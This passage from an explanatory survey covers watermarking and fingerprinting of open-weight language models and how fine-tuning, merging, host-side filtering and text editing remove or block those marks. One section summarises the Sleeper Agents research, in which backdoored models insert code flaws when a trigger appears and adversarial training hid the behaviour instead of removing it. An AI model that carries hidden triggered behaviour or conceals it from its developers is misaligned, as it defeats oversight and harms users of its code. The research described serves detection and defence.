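Fine-tuning on a token raises that token's probability and lowers the probabilities of the others. Three-quarters of the tokens in ordinary text are red, so training on it pulls the watermarked model's share of green tokens back towards a quarter. General web text has this effect in every kind of context, while a mathematics dataset has it mainly in mathematics.

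Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, tested this explanation on a marked version of Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary text made the mark nearly undetectable, but fine-tuning on text with the same watermark preserved it. They also reversed the boost to generate text with unusually many red tokens, and training on this text greatly weakened the mark. Generating such text requires the key, but someone without it can still make the mark nearly undetectable by fine-tuning on ordinary text.

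Their own watermark, OpenMark, differs from Gu and colleagues' in two ways. Instead of using a fixed rule for the green lists, a small neural network chooses which tokens to boost, and it trains alongside the language model, so the two can settle on a pattern that the language model is able to learn. The owner keeps the small network as the detector. The second difference is in the training loss:

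L = L_mark(θ) + β [L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − α g/‖g‖)]

L_mark measures how far the model's probabilities are from the boosted ones, L_anti is the corresponding error for the reversed boost, and g is the gradient of L_anti. The bracketed term is how much one small training step towards red-heavy text would reduce L_anti. Training keeps this amount small, so that a step in the most damaging direction erases less of the mark. TAR similarly simulates attacks on a model's safeguards, but over 64 steps.

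OpenMark lasted longer than earlier trained-in watermarks on the same model. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 57% of texts after a half-and-half merge with the original model, compared with at most 34% for the earlier methods. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, it caught 70%, compared with at most 48%. OpenMark's detection rate took about 900 steps to fall to the level the best earlier method reached in 300. This helps against short fine-tuning runs, but after 1,500 steps the detector caught only 37% of texts, or 17% at a 1% false-positive rate.

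### More watermarked text in training

Gloaguen and colleagues also tested whether a watermark survives fine-tuning better if the model has trained on more marked text. They trained the green list into three versions of a model based on GPT-2, which is far smaller than Llama 2. The first version learned the watermark after pretraining, from about 40 million tokens, and the second did the same from about 9 billion. The third started from random weights and learned only by imitating a watermarked teacher, over 9 billion tokens. The table shows detection rates after full fine-tuning at a 5% false-positive rate, each based on 1,000 texts.

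| Fine-tuning data | 40 million tokens, after pretraining | 9 billion, after pretraining | 9 billion, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, 500 steps | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics, 500 steps | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Training on more marked text made the watermark last longer in every case. Learning the watermark from the start of pretraining gave further protection against narrow fine-tuning on mathematics, but slightly less against broad fine-tuning on web text. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a model that has only ever learned to produce marked text keeps doing so on other subjects when it is trained on mathematics. The test texts were again continuations of news articles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the watermark survived in mathematical answers.

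Training on more watermarked text helped only up to a point. In a follow-up experiment, a model that learned the mark from somewhat over a billion tokens kept it better than models trained for longer, and beyond about 5 billion tokens extra training made almost no difference. After long training on web text, detection had been only 11 percentage points higher for a model that learned the mark from 225 times as much text. The absolute figures may not carry over to larger models, since even the version trained on 40 million tokens kept its mark far better than Llama 2 had.

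### Training a mark to survive merging

Users of open models often merge two fine-tuned versions to combine their skills, or merge a fine-tuned model with its parent to recover abilities that it lost. In July 2026, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, presented a watermark designed for this. They begin with the original weights θ₀ and a trainable copy θ, as Gu and colleagues did, but merge the two before computing the loss at each step:

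θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, with α drawn at random between 0.1 and 1

The method trains the merged model θ_M to match the watermarked teacher and passes the resulting correction back to θ. The 5,000 training steps cover every degree of dilution, from the full watermarked model to a mixture that is 90% original. To limit the damage to the text, the method boosts only the 100 tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. Training took about 48 GPU-hours, three times as many as the standard method in the same experiments.

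Before merging, the new watermark was no stronger than the standard green list. At a 1% false-positive rate, its detector caught 98.0% of English texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 98.7% for the green list. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of each marked model on mathematics and another on German, and merged the two copies in equal parts. The table compares each merged model's detection rate with the higher of its two parents' rates, also at 1% false positives.

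| Test text | Standard: better parent | Standard: merged | Merge-resistant: better parent | Merge-resistant: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 47.0% |
| German | 41.4% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| Mathematics | 25.0% | 8.3% | 28.5% | 53.0% |

With the new training, merging fine-tuned copies strengthened a watermark that fine-tuning had weakened. This is probably because the weakening came from changes specific to each copy's data. Averaging halves those changes, and the new training had prepared the watermark to work in diluted weights. Across the realistic merges tested with this merging method, the new training raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by 51 at most.

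The method also worked with two other trained-in watermarks. It raised their detection rates after a half-and-half merge with the original model from about 7% and 2% to about 88% and 87%. On Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, with the settings the researchers had chosen for Llama, it raised the green list's detection rate after the same merge from 27% to 45%. The detection rate for GaussMark, which they tested without any special training, fell from 89% to 34%. Adapting the method to GaussMark would require a different training procedure, which they leave to future work.

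Merging the marked model with the unmarked original was a reasonable worst case for detecting the watermark after a merge. Scharff and colleagues compared it with merges in which every parent came from the marked model, matching the marked model's share of the final weights. The merge with the original had the lower detection rate in 93% of cases, which supports using it as a quick test. The pattern did not hold for TIES, a merging method that keeps the largest changes to the weights instead of averaging them all.

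A developer can simulate a merge during training more easily than it can simulate fine-tuning. When a user merges a watermarked model with its original, the resulting weights lie on a line between the two models' weights, and the developer can train for points all along it. The direction of fine-tuning, however, depends on data the developer has never seen. Before fine-tuning, the detectors caught about 99% of German texts from each of Scharff and colleagues' two watermarked models. After fine-tuning on German, they caught 17% from the merge-resistant model and 14% from the standard one.

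## Ownership fingerprints that answer to a secret trigger

A fingerprint only has to appear in replies to questions the owner picks, whereas a text watermark has to appear in almost everything a model writes, because its owner can't choose which texts will need checking. The rest of a fingerprinted model's behaviour can therefore stay as it was, and the owner can ask as many questions as the test needs.

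The suspect is usually a company that runs a copied model on its own computers and sells access to it, so the original model's owner can query the copy but can't inspect its weights. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case from 2024, in which outsiders queried a model called Llama3-V and found signs that it was derived, without credit, from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Llama3-V's developers withdrew it.

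### From image classifiers to language models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Security researchers first studied backdoors as sabotage, but in 2018 Adi, Baum and colleagues used them as proof of ownership in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They trained image classifiers to give randomly chosen labels to a set of abstract pictures. With 100 pictures and ten possible labels, somebody else's classifier would have a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of matching every label.

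Instructional Fingerprinting, which Jiashu Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to language models. The owner fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to eight strange queries. In one version, the query contains a jumble of Chinese, Japanese and Russian characters, a request to decrypt it, and a hint that it is a fingerprint message. The model replies that the message is the Japanese word for "hedgehog".

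Such a query is easy to spot. Scalable Fingerprinting, an earlier method by Nasery and others, instead uses up to 1,024 ordinary questions and trains the model to give plausible but unusual answers. Both methods depend on the model reproducing memorised text. If a reply has 20 tokens and fine-tuning leaves each one with a 90% chance of being correct, the whole reply is correct only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time.

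### Watermarking only the French replies

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) replaces the memorised answer with a green-list watermark that appears in only one domain, such as French. The owner asks the suspect model ordinary questions in French and counts the green tokens in its replies.

To plant the fingerprint, they train a copy of the model with two losses. On French text, the copy learns to match the original model's boosted probabilities, just as Gu and colleagues' watermarked student did. On other text, they minimise

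L_reg = Σ max(p_θ(v) − p₀(v), 0)

where p₀(v) and p_θ(v) are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to token v, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary at every position. The loss is zero only if the two models agree exactly, so it keeps the watermark out of the other domains. Training took 2,500 steps and 82 million tokens, at a cost of about $6.

The detector joins the replies to 1,000 questions into one long text, which lets it find a very weak mark. Suppose that fine-tuning has worn the watermark down until only 27% of tokens are green, compared with 25% in unmarked text. A single 200-token reply would have 54 green tokens instead of 50, and a z-score of 0.65, which means nothing. The detector counts each repeated pair of neighbouring tokens only once, so suppose that 100,000 distinct pairs remain in the joined text. Then

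z = (27,000 − 25,000) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 100,000) ≈ 14.6

A z-score of 3.1 is enough to hold the test's false-positive rate to one in a thousand. A text watermark can't gain strength this way, because the person checking a suspicious essay has only the essay to test.

Gloaguen and colleagues put the French watermark and the two older fingerprints into three models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They changed the models and ran each ownership test five times. Every test succeeded on the unchanged models. The table gives the share of tests that succeeded after each change, with the models in order of size.

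| Change | Instructional | Scalable | French watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to talk like a pirate | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| 4-bit quantization | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.0, 0.2 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Pruning half the weights | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Full fine-tuning on Alpaca | 0.0, 0.0, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics | 0.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
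| Full fine-tuning on French chat | 0.0, 0.0, 0.4 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |

Fine-tuning on French chat was the hardest test for the new method, because it trains the model on unmarked text in the same domain that carries the mark. Each reply carried a weaker signal afterwards, but 100 questions were still enough to detect the mark in the 8-billion-parameter model.

The watermark lowered GPT-5-mini's average rating of the largest model's French replies from 6.9 to 4.8 out of 10, although the model's score on a French benchmark barely changed. A weaker watermark does less damage but takes more questions to detect.

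In September 2026, Hong, Peng and colleagues compared the French watermark with their own fingerprint, SimPrint, in *From Bits to Beliefs*. The watermark passed eight of nine fine-tuning tests but failed all twelve merging tests, which Gloaguen and colleagues had not included. Merging also badly weakened trained-in watermarks in Llama 2. However, Hong and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they ran each test in a single configuration.

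SimPrint spreads an owner's name over 192 questions with two possible answers each, and edits the model so that it changes its answer to about half of them. An error-correcting code groups the answers into 24 symbols of eight bits. The owner can recover the name if

2e + r ≤ 16

where e is the number of wrong symbols and r the number of unreadable ones. Up to eight symbols can therefore be wrong. SimPrint passed every fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization test in the main comparison. Like the French watermark, it collects evidence from many replies and doesn't need any particular one to be right.

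### Why one marked language lasted better than all of them

Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version of the 3-billion-parameter model with the watermark in every domain. They fine-tuned this version and the French-only one on Alpaca, Dolly or mathematics data, none of which was chosen to attack the French mark. They then tested both with French questions, and the mark was much easier to detect in the French-only version. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it.

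A likely reason is that the French-only model already predicts English without a boost, so training on ordinary English text gives it little to unlearn. In a model that also watermarks English, such training weakens the English boost, just as ordinary web text did for Llama 2. The French mark then fades too if the model uses some of the same weights to produce the boost in both languages.

Unequal training data may also have contributed. The fully watermarked model trained for the same number of steps on an even mixture of web text, mathematics and French, so it saw only about a third as much marked French. In the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, training on more marked text made watermarks last longer. A fairer test would give both models the same amount of French.

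### Blocking the ownership test

All these tests assume that the suspect passes on whatever the model writes. Nasery and colleagues tested ten published schemes against a dishonest host who controls the software between the model and its users, and who knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the secret queries. In their summary, 94% to 100% of the ownership queries failed for nine of the schemes, and 65% failed for the French-style watermark.

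In their simplest attack, the host suppresses the model's top choices at the start of a reply, because a model that has memorised a fingerprint gives its secret answer a very high probability. This can defeat a test that looks for an exact answer, but the secret word may still appear later in the reply. More elaborate versions also suppress similar words or look ahead for an answer that keeps recurring, but they can spoil correct answers to ordinary questions.

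A second family of attacks avoids much of this damage by interfering only when the model is unusually sure of its next word, as it tends to be when reciting a memorised fingerprint. With this check added, the host blocked every Instructional Fingerprinting query while losing less than 5% of the model's usefulness, even when the owner accepted the secret word anywhere in the reply. Under similarly lenient rules, the attacks blocked 95% of queries for Chain & Hash and about 90% for FPEdit, which plants its answers by editing specific weights and leaves the model less overconfident. They blocked only about 70% for one model with EditMF, whose owner can ask the same question in several ways.

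A host can detect some fingerprints from the query alone. Three of the schemes optimise their queries with an automated search, which makes the queries look like random strings. The host can run each incoming query through a small language model and refuse those with a high perplexity. This blocked all the ownership queries for the three schemes, with almost no effect on ordinary users.

The fourth family of attacks targets statistical fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues planted the French-style watermark in medical text, then attacked it by comparing the marked model's probabilities with those of another model that used the same vocabulary. The comparison revealed some of the green tokens, which the software then made less likely. The model kept 92% of its usefulness.

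This attack's 65% success rate is misleading because Nasery and colleagues judged each reply separately, counting a query as blocked if its p-value was at least 0.01. The other 35% of replies still showed the watermark, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Gloaguen and colleagues' detector, which combines the evidence from 1,000 replies, would very probably have caught the model. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that more queries would help the owner, but point out that they might also reveal the secret domain to the host.

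A host who knows the domain can refuse every question in it, though for a language as common as French that would drive away many customers. The two groups disagree about how well the domain stays hidden. Gloaguen and colleagues planted a watermark in mathematical text and could not detect it in replies about code, medicine or general subjects, even with 1,000 queries. Nasery and colleagues prompted their medical model with single common English words and found the watermark in about 35% of the resulting texts.

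Owners can also lose a fingerprint by using it. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, point out that an owner who sues may have to reveal a query and its answer in court. The defendant can pass them to someone else with a stolen copy, who then trains that copy to forget them. iSeal keeps part of the secret outside the model, in an encoder that scrambles a new text for each dispute, which the fingerprinted model has learned to unscramble. Xiong and colleagues report success on 12 models against more than ten attacks. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, iSeal failed all the merging tests. On one of the three models, however, it worked only 10% of the time even before any changes, so the results for that model are weak evidence about persistence.

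### Why fine-tuning tests did not predict this

Most developers of fingerprints had tested them by fine-tuning the model on unrelated data and repeating the secret queries, which shows whether the answer is still in the weights. Nasery and colleagues' attacks left the weights unchanged and required no training by the host. In the removal game, the fingerprint would have counted as fully intact, but the owner could not have proved ownership.

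Training a fingerprint to survive fine-tuning can make it easier to block. The more strongly a model memorises the fingerprint's answer, the more fine-tuning is needed to remove it, but strong memorisation also produces the overconfidence that the host looks for. Nasery and colleagues cite evidence that fingerprints with less confident answers are easier to lose in fine-tuning. An owner who chooses the training strength by how well the fingerprint survives will therefore tend to end up with a fingerprint that is easier to detect.

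The queries present a similar trade-off. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) reports that the strange queries of Instructional Fingerprinting had an average perplexity of 1,048, compared with 48 for Alpaca's instructions and 166 for Dolly's. Chain & Hash, which uses natural questions, scored 86, but the paper describes it as less robust to further training and merging.

EverTracer uses ordinary news articles instead of secret answers. The owner fine-tunes the model on 100 articles and later checks whether the suspect model assigns them higher probabilities than slightly reworded versions, using a second model to correct for articles that are predictable anyway. On unaltered models, EverTracer identified at least 97% of the articles at a 5% false-positive rate. But the check requires the suspect model's probabilities, which a dishonest host can withhold.

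### Hidden triggers that nobody wants

Other research treats the hidden trigger as a threat that the model's developer tries to remove. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some tests, this taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

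Later work in 2024 made these backdoors look less secure. Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after a certain date. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples removed these backdoors fairly well. It worked less well on simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in a larger model. Another group at Anthropic found that they could use a simple classifier on a sleeper agent's internal activations to predict when it was about to misbehave, without needing to know the trigger. They warned that the classifier might work less well on deceptive behaviour that nobody had planted.

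Someone trying to remove a fingerprint or a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Their training data almost never contain it, so training has no triggered responses to correct. The French-only watermark probably benefited from the same effect when the fine-tuning data were in English.

A secret trigger alone does not make a behaviour last, though. The two older fingerprints also had secret triggers, and fine-tuning on Alpaca nearly always destroyed them. This is possibly because the sleeper agents had learned a general behaviour from many examples, while a model with an instructional fingerprint had learned one exact answer to eight queries. Small changes to the weights can disrupt an exact answer more easily than a general behaviour. Secrecy also does not prevent detection, since both the dishonest host and the Anthropic classifier detected the triggered behaviour by its side effects.

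### Marks and family resemblance in the weights

If the suspect publishes its weights, or a court orders access to them, the owner can look for a mark there and no filter can interfere. Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, designed such a mark for models that pass through several hands, so that each contributor can add one. A secret key selects a group of weights for each bit of the contributor's identity and gives every weight in the group a sign, φ = +1 or −1. The bit is 1 if

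z = Σ φᵢ wᵢ

is positive and 0 otherwise. When planting the mark, the contributor adjusts the weights slightly until z is at least 0.5 from zero on the correct side.

Fine-tuning changes the weights in ways unrelated to the secret signs, so most of its effect on z cancels out. If fine-tuning moves each of the 1,000 weights in a group by 0.005, z typically changes by about 0.005 × √1,000 ≈ 0.16, which is too little to flip the bit. Someone with the key could choose the movements so that their effects add up, changing z by 5. Each bit is also stored in several parts of the model and read by majority vote.

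Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models from Meta's OPT family, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters. They put each model through three rounds of full fine-tuning on medicine, law or mathematics and added a new mark after each round. All four marks, including the original, were still fully readable at the end. Two earlier methods lost many of their bits in the same test on the smallest model.

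Higher learning rates damaged the mark more. The main experiments used 5 × 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁴, the owner could still read 91% of the bits, and at 10⁻², 78%, just above the 75% needed to accept a claim. That threshold is rather low for a 32-bit mark. If a wrong key gives random bits, at least 24 of the 32 will match about once in 285 attempts, and Zhang and colleagues saw one false match in 200. Longer marks would reduce this risk, and the team recovered a 512-bit mark without error.

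The tests did not include an attacker who reorders the units inside a layer, along with their connections. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but moves the weights away from the positions that the key selects. An owner who kept the original model might be able to restore the order, although Zhang and colleagues designed the test to work without that model.

Owners can also look for shared ancestry without planting anything in a model. According to Xu and colleagues, some methods compare two models' weights directly, while others compare their internal activations on the same text. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a formal statistical test of the null hypothesis that the two models began training from separate random weights. Reordering a model's internal units produces a model that the same training process was equally likely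 to yield, so they can compare the real pair's similarity with that of many reordered pairs. If the real pair is more similar than each of 99 reordered pairs, the p-value is 1/100.

Such tests also work for models released before anyone thought to fingerprint them, and there is no planted mark to remove. But the tests only show that two models are related, so the owner still has to prove which came first. Planted fingerprints also need evidence of timing, because a dishonest claimant could query someone else's model and invent a secret that fits its replies. Hong and colleagues therefore have the owner register a cryptographic hash of the secret with a timestamping service before releasing the model. This fixes the date and contents of the secret without revealing it.

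## A proof that a watermark cannot be removed, and what it assumes

Experiments test watermarks and fingerprints only against the attacks that researchers thought of trying, whereas a proof could cover every attack of a given kind. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, anyone who removes its weight-level watermark must also ruin the model. Yet when other researchers put this watermark into Llama 2, a short run of ordinary fine-tuning removed most of it without making the text worse. This is consistent with the theorem, because fine-tuning uses information that the theorem assumes an attacker lacks.

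### Secret noise in the output biases

In some language models, each token's logit includes a bias, a fixed number that the model adds whatever the context. Christ and colleagues add a small random number to each bias:

w = w* + Δ, with each Δ_t drawn from N(0, ε²)

Here w* is the list of original biases, w is the released list and Δ is the secret key. A token with Δ_t = 0.6 becomes e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times as likely, relative to a token with Δ_t = 0. Δ doesn't depend on the previous token, unlike the green lists in most text watermarks.

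The owner can look for the watermark in a suspect model's weights or in its text. To test a list of biases z, the owner computes the inner product

S = Σ (z_t − w*_t) Δ_t

If nobody has changed the biases, S is the sum of the squares of the noise, which is close to ε²n for a vocabulary of n tokens. For an unrelated model, the positive and negative terms in S tend to cancel. The detector reports a watermark if S exceeds a set fraction of ε²n and z is not too far from the released biases.

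To test a text, the owner lists the distinct tokens in it and adds up their Δ values. The total should be close to zero for unmarked text and positive for marked text. If the original model assigned every token the same probability, the average Δ of a token from the marked model would be ε². With ε = 0.6 and 100 distinct tokens, marked text would total about 36, and unmarked text would total zero, give or take 6. Real text is much more predictable, so its signal is weaker.

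Christ and colleagues tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, with texts of up to 300 tokens. The detector caught at least 80% of marked texts when ε was 0.5 or higher. The mathematical guarantee for texts this short is much weaker. It limits the share of missed texts to about exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. For ε = 0.3, the limit is still about 37% at 125 distinct tokens, and most of the generated texts had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

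### The definition and the proof

Christ and colleagues define an unremovable watermark with a version of the removal game:

1. The developer picks a random key and adds the watermark to the original weights w*.
2. The attacker receives the marked weights w and produces new weights z.
3. The attacker wins if the detector misses the watermark in z and the distance ‖z − w*‖ is below a set limit.

The distance, √Σ(z_t − w*_t)², replaces the usefulness floor. The watermark is unremovable if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of winning, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n as n grows.

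The main assumption is that an attacker who has seen w has no idea in which direction w* lies. Formally, the attacker's beliefs about w* follow a Gaussian distribution centred on w, with a standard deviation of ε for each bias.

Let u = z − w be the attacker's change. Then z − w* = Δ + u, and the detector's score becomes

S = ‖Δ‖² + u · Δ

The proof then takes four steps:

1. ‖Δ‖² is almost certainly close to ε²n, so the watermark itself has a length of about ε√n.
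2. To remove the watermark, the attacker has to cancel most of this score, which requires u · Δ to be roughly −ε²n.
3. The attacker chooses u without knowing the direction of Δ. A Gaussian distribution of this kind looks the same in every direction, so u · Δ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation ε‖u‖.
4. Such a number rarely falls more than about √(log n) standard deviations below its mean. The attacker therefore needs ε‖u‖√(log n) to be about ε²n, which makes ‖u‖ about εn/√(log n).

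A change that long also takes z far from w*, since w is only about ε√n away from w*, and the attacker loses.

A flat boundary perpendicular to the line from w to w* separates marked weights from unmarked ones. Someone who knew that line could cross the boundary with a short step along it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a step in a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, so it has to be very long to cross.

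Adding the watermark thus changes the biases by a distance of order √n, and removing it takes a change of order n/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the second change is about 57 times as large as the first with base-2 logarithms, or 68 times with natural logarithms. These figures are rough because the theorem ignores constant factors. With ε = 0.6, a change 57 times as large would shift a typical bias by about 34. Some tokens would then become e³⁴ times more likely than others in every context, and the model would write gibberish.

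Christ and colleagues also simulated an attack on OPT-6.7B by adding more random noise to the marked biases. When the new noise was as large as the watermark and ε was at least 0.6, the detector still caught over 80% of texts. With noise twice as large and ε = 1, it caught at least half, although text quality had fallen to 0 out of 100, compared with 60 for unmarked text. However, an attacker with no information would use random noise, so the experiment could not test the assumption that attackers have no information.

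### What an attacker can find out

The assumption is reasonable only if the original biases were hard to guess. Suppose an attacker knows that biases in similar models are spread around zero with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the best guess for an original bias is

[s² / (s² + ε²)] × w_t

If s is much larger than ε, the fraction is close to 1, and the best guess is close to the released bias, as the theorem requires. If s is 0.1 and ε is 0.6, the fraction is about 0.03, and the attacker can remove nearly all the noise by shrinking every bias by 97%. If the model had no output biases before its developer added the watermark, s is zero and the attacker knows the original values exactly.

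Ordinary text reveals more about the biases. If a word makes up 1% of human writing and 1.8% of the model's writing on the same subjects, its bias is probably about 0.6 too high. *OpenStamp* makes the same objection and compares the biases to a single fixed green list.

The attacker doesn't need to know every bias. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the attacker's chosen direction and the direction that leads straight back to w*. Cancelling the score takes a change 1/ρ times as long as the watermark, so the change must be twice the watermark's length if ρ = 0.5 and ten times its length if ρ = 0.1. The factor of 57 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.018, about what a very lucky blind guess would achieve.

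Christ and colleagues acknowledge that no watermark can withstand an attacker who knows enough about good text, because they could train a new model instead. The theorem therefore covers only people who have the weights but learn nothing useful about the original model from anywhere else, but most people who download an open model can also download large amounts of human writing.

### The practical test on Llama 2

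Gloaguen and colleagues tested this watermark on Llama-2-7B, with ε = 0.6. Llama 2 has no output biases, and according to their paper neither does any other prominent open model, so they had to add biases to hold the noise. Anyone who downloads such a model can switch the added biases off, an objection that Xue and colleagues also make.

For each change, the table gives the share of 200-token texts that the detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate and the assumption that the change violates. Switching off the biases restores the original model, so nobody needed to measure its effect.

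| Change to the marked model | Texts detected | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | – |
| Switching off the added biases | – | The attacker can't guess the original biases |
| LoRA on web text, 2,500 steps | 0.62 | Only the output biases change |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 0.24 | Both of these |

LoRA fine-tuning left the added biases unchanged, so the score S was also unchanged, and an owner with access to the weights would have found the watermark at full strength. But other layers had learned to offset these biases, so the watermark faded from the text. Christ and colleagues' proof for text allows the attacker to change only the output biases. They argue informally that someone who removed the watermark by changing other weights could use the new model to find equally good changes to the biases, and they leave a formal proof to future work. Even if that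 is right, the extended theorem would apply only to attackers who lack information about the original model, and the web text supplies some of that information.

Full fine-tuning used the same information, and here too most of the correction probably happened outside the biases. At a typical learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 500 training steps can move a weight by only about 0.005, less than 1% of the typical noise. Fine-tuning slightly improved the model's text as measured by perplexity, which fell from 7.5 to 7.1.

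The theorem's third weak point is that it measures quality by distance. Adding 1,000 to every bias would leave the model's text unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. But it would move the biases by about 224,000, and the theorem's limit is about 7,600 for ε = 0.6 and n = 50,000, so the model would count as ruined. The weight detector would also reject it for being too far from the released biases, although the text detector would still work. The owner could prevent this by subtracting the average bias before comparing. A more general solution is to measure changes in the model's output instead of its weights.

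The watermark held up better against changes that weren't meant to remove it. After a half-and-half merge with the original model, the detector caught 93% of texts, compared with 50% for the trained-in green list. The original model had no output biases, so merging only shrank the noise to about 71% of its size. After 500 steps of LoRA training on web text, the detector still caught 94% of texts.

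GaussMark and OpenStamp put the watermark in weights that the model needs, so there is no separate part to remove. Block and colleagues' guarantees for GaussMark cover detection, not removal. When OpenStamp's developers replaced the marked matrix with random numbers and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked model.

### A bound based on logits

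A more recent theorem makes no assumption about what the attacker knows. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) considers an owner who still has both the original and the marked model. Each token v contributes log[q(v)/p(v)] to the evidence for a watermark, where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original and marked models, respectively, assign to v.

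Let d be the list of changes that the watermark makes to the logits at some point in the text, and let r be the list of further changes caused by fine-tuning. The span of a list is its largest value minus its smallest. Shekhar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can change the average evidence per token by at most

span(d) × tanh(span(r) / 4)

Adding the same number to every logit has a span of zero and so counts as no change.

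If all tokens were equally likely beforehand, a green-list watermark that adds 2 to the logits of a quarter of them gives average evidence of about 0.47 per token. If fine-tuning exactly reversed the boost, the average would fall to about −0.45, a drop of 0.92. With both spans equal to 2, the formula's maximum is also 0.92. So a change to the logits no larger than the watermark's own is enough to remove it, if the change goes in the right direction.

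For small changes, the effect on the evidence is approximately the covariance of d and r, which is negative when fine-tuning tends to lower the logits that the watermark raised. Shekhar and colleagues tested this estimate on OpenStamp watermarks in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and it closely tracked the measured loss of evidence. On 64-token texts, 8-bit quantization and pruning 30% of the weights left detection rates between 86% and 95%. After 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text, the rates fell to 29% and 12% on the two models.

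The paper also includes a method for certifying an upper limit on the share of marked texts that a detector will miss after a given change. The limit holds even if the attacker knows everything about the original model. But all eight limits calculated in the paper were 100%, which no detector can exceed, so the method has not yet guaranteed that any marked text will be caught.

### Removing the watermark from the text instead

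Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove what looks like the opposite of Christ and colleagues' theorem. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the text significantly worse. They show that no strong watermark exists, even if the key is secret, for an attacker with two abilities:

- *Judging quality.* The attacker can tell whether a text answers the prompt as well as the watermarked one did.
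- *Making small changes.* The attacker can alter a text at random with a reasonable chance of keeping its quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker makes random changes one at a time and rejects those that lower the quality, which is a random walk through the set of good answers. Under the second assumption, after enough steps the result no longer depends on the starting text. The walk never uses the key, so the final text is independent of the key, and the detector is no more likely to flag it than any other unmarked text. With a 10% false-positive rate, the attacker escapes detection about 90% of the time. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half that rate, because it assumes only that the walk works for starting texts of median quality or better.

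The final text can differ in meaning from the original. For example, a student who wants to hide the use of a chatbot only needs a different essay that would earn the same grade as the chatbot's.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on news articles that Llama-2-7B wrote with a green-list watermark. A much weaker model replaced short passages, and other models judged the quality. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 preferred the originals to the edited versions only slightly, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the weaker model wrote 40 texts on its own, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time, so the attacker did not need a model as good as the watermarked one.

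Both assumptions are open to question. Zhang and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that judging a text is no harder than writing it and that better models will be better judges. Small changes that preserve quality are impossible if a prompt has only one good answer, though such a prompt leaves no room for a watermark either. The theorem also doesn't establish how many steps a walk through real essays would take. Zhang and colleagues still see a use for weaker watermarks, for instance to keep AI-generated text out of training data or to catch people who make little effort to hide their use of AI.

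This theorem covers attacks that edit a model's outputs and leave its weights unchanged. An attacker who removes the watermark from one essay must repeat the work for the next, because the model is still watermarked. Christ and colleagues' attacker wants new weights that produce unmarked text without further editing. A watermark could therefore be impossible to remove from the weights but still removable from every text. The attacker in this earlier theorem can also judge quality, which is a form of knowledge about good text. Christ and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for limiting such knowledge in their own attacker.

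### Watermarks on programs

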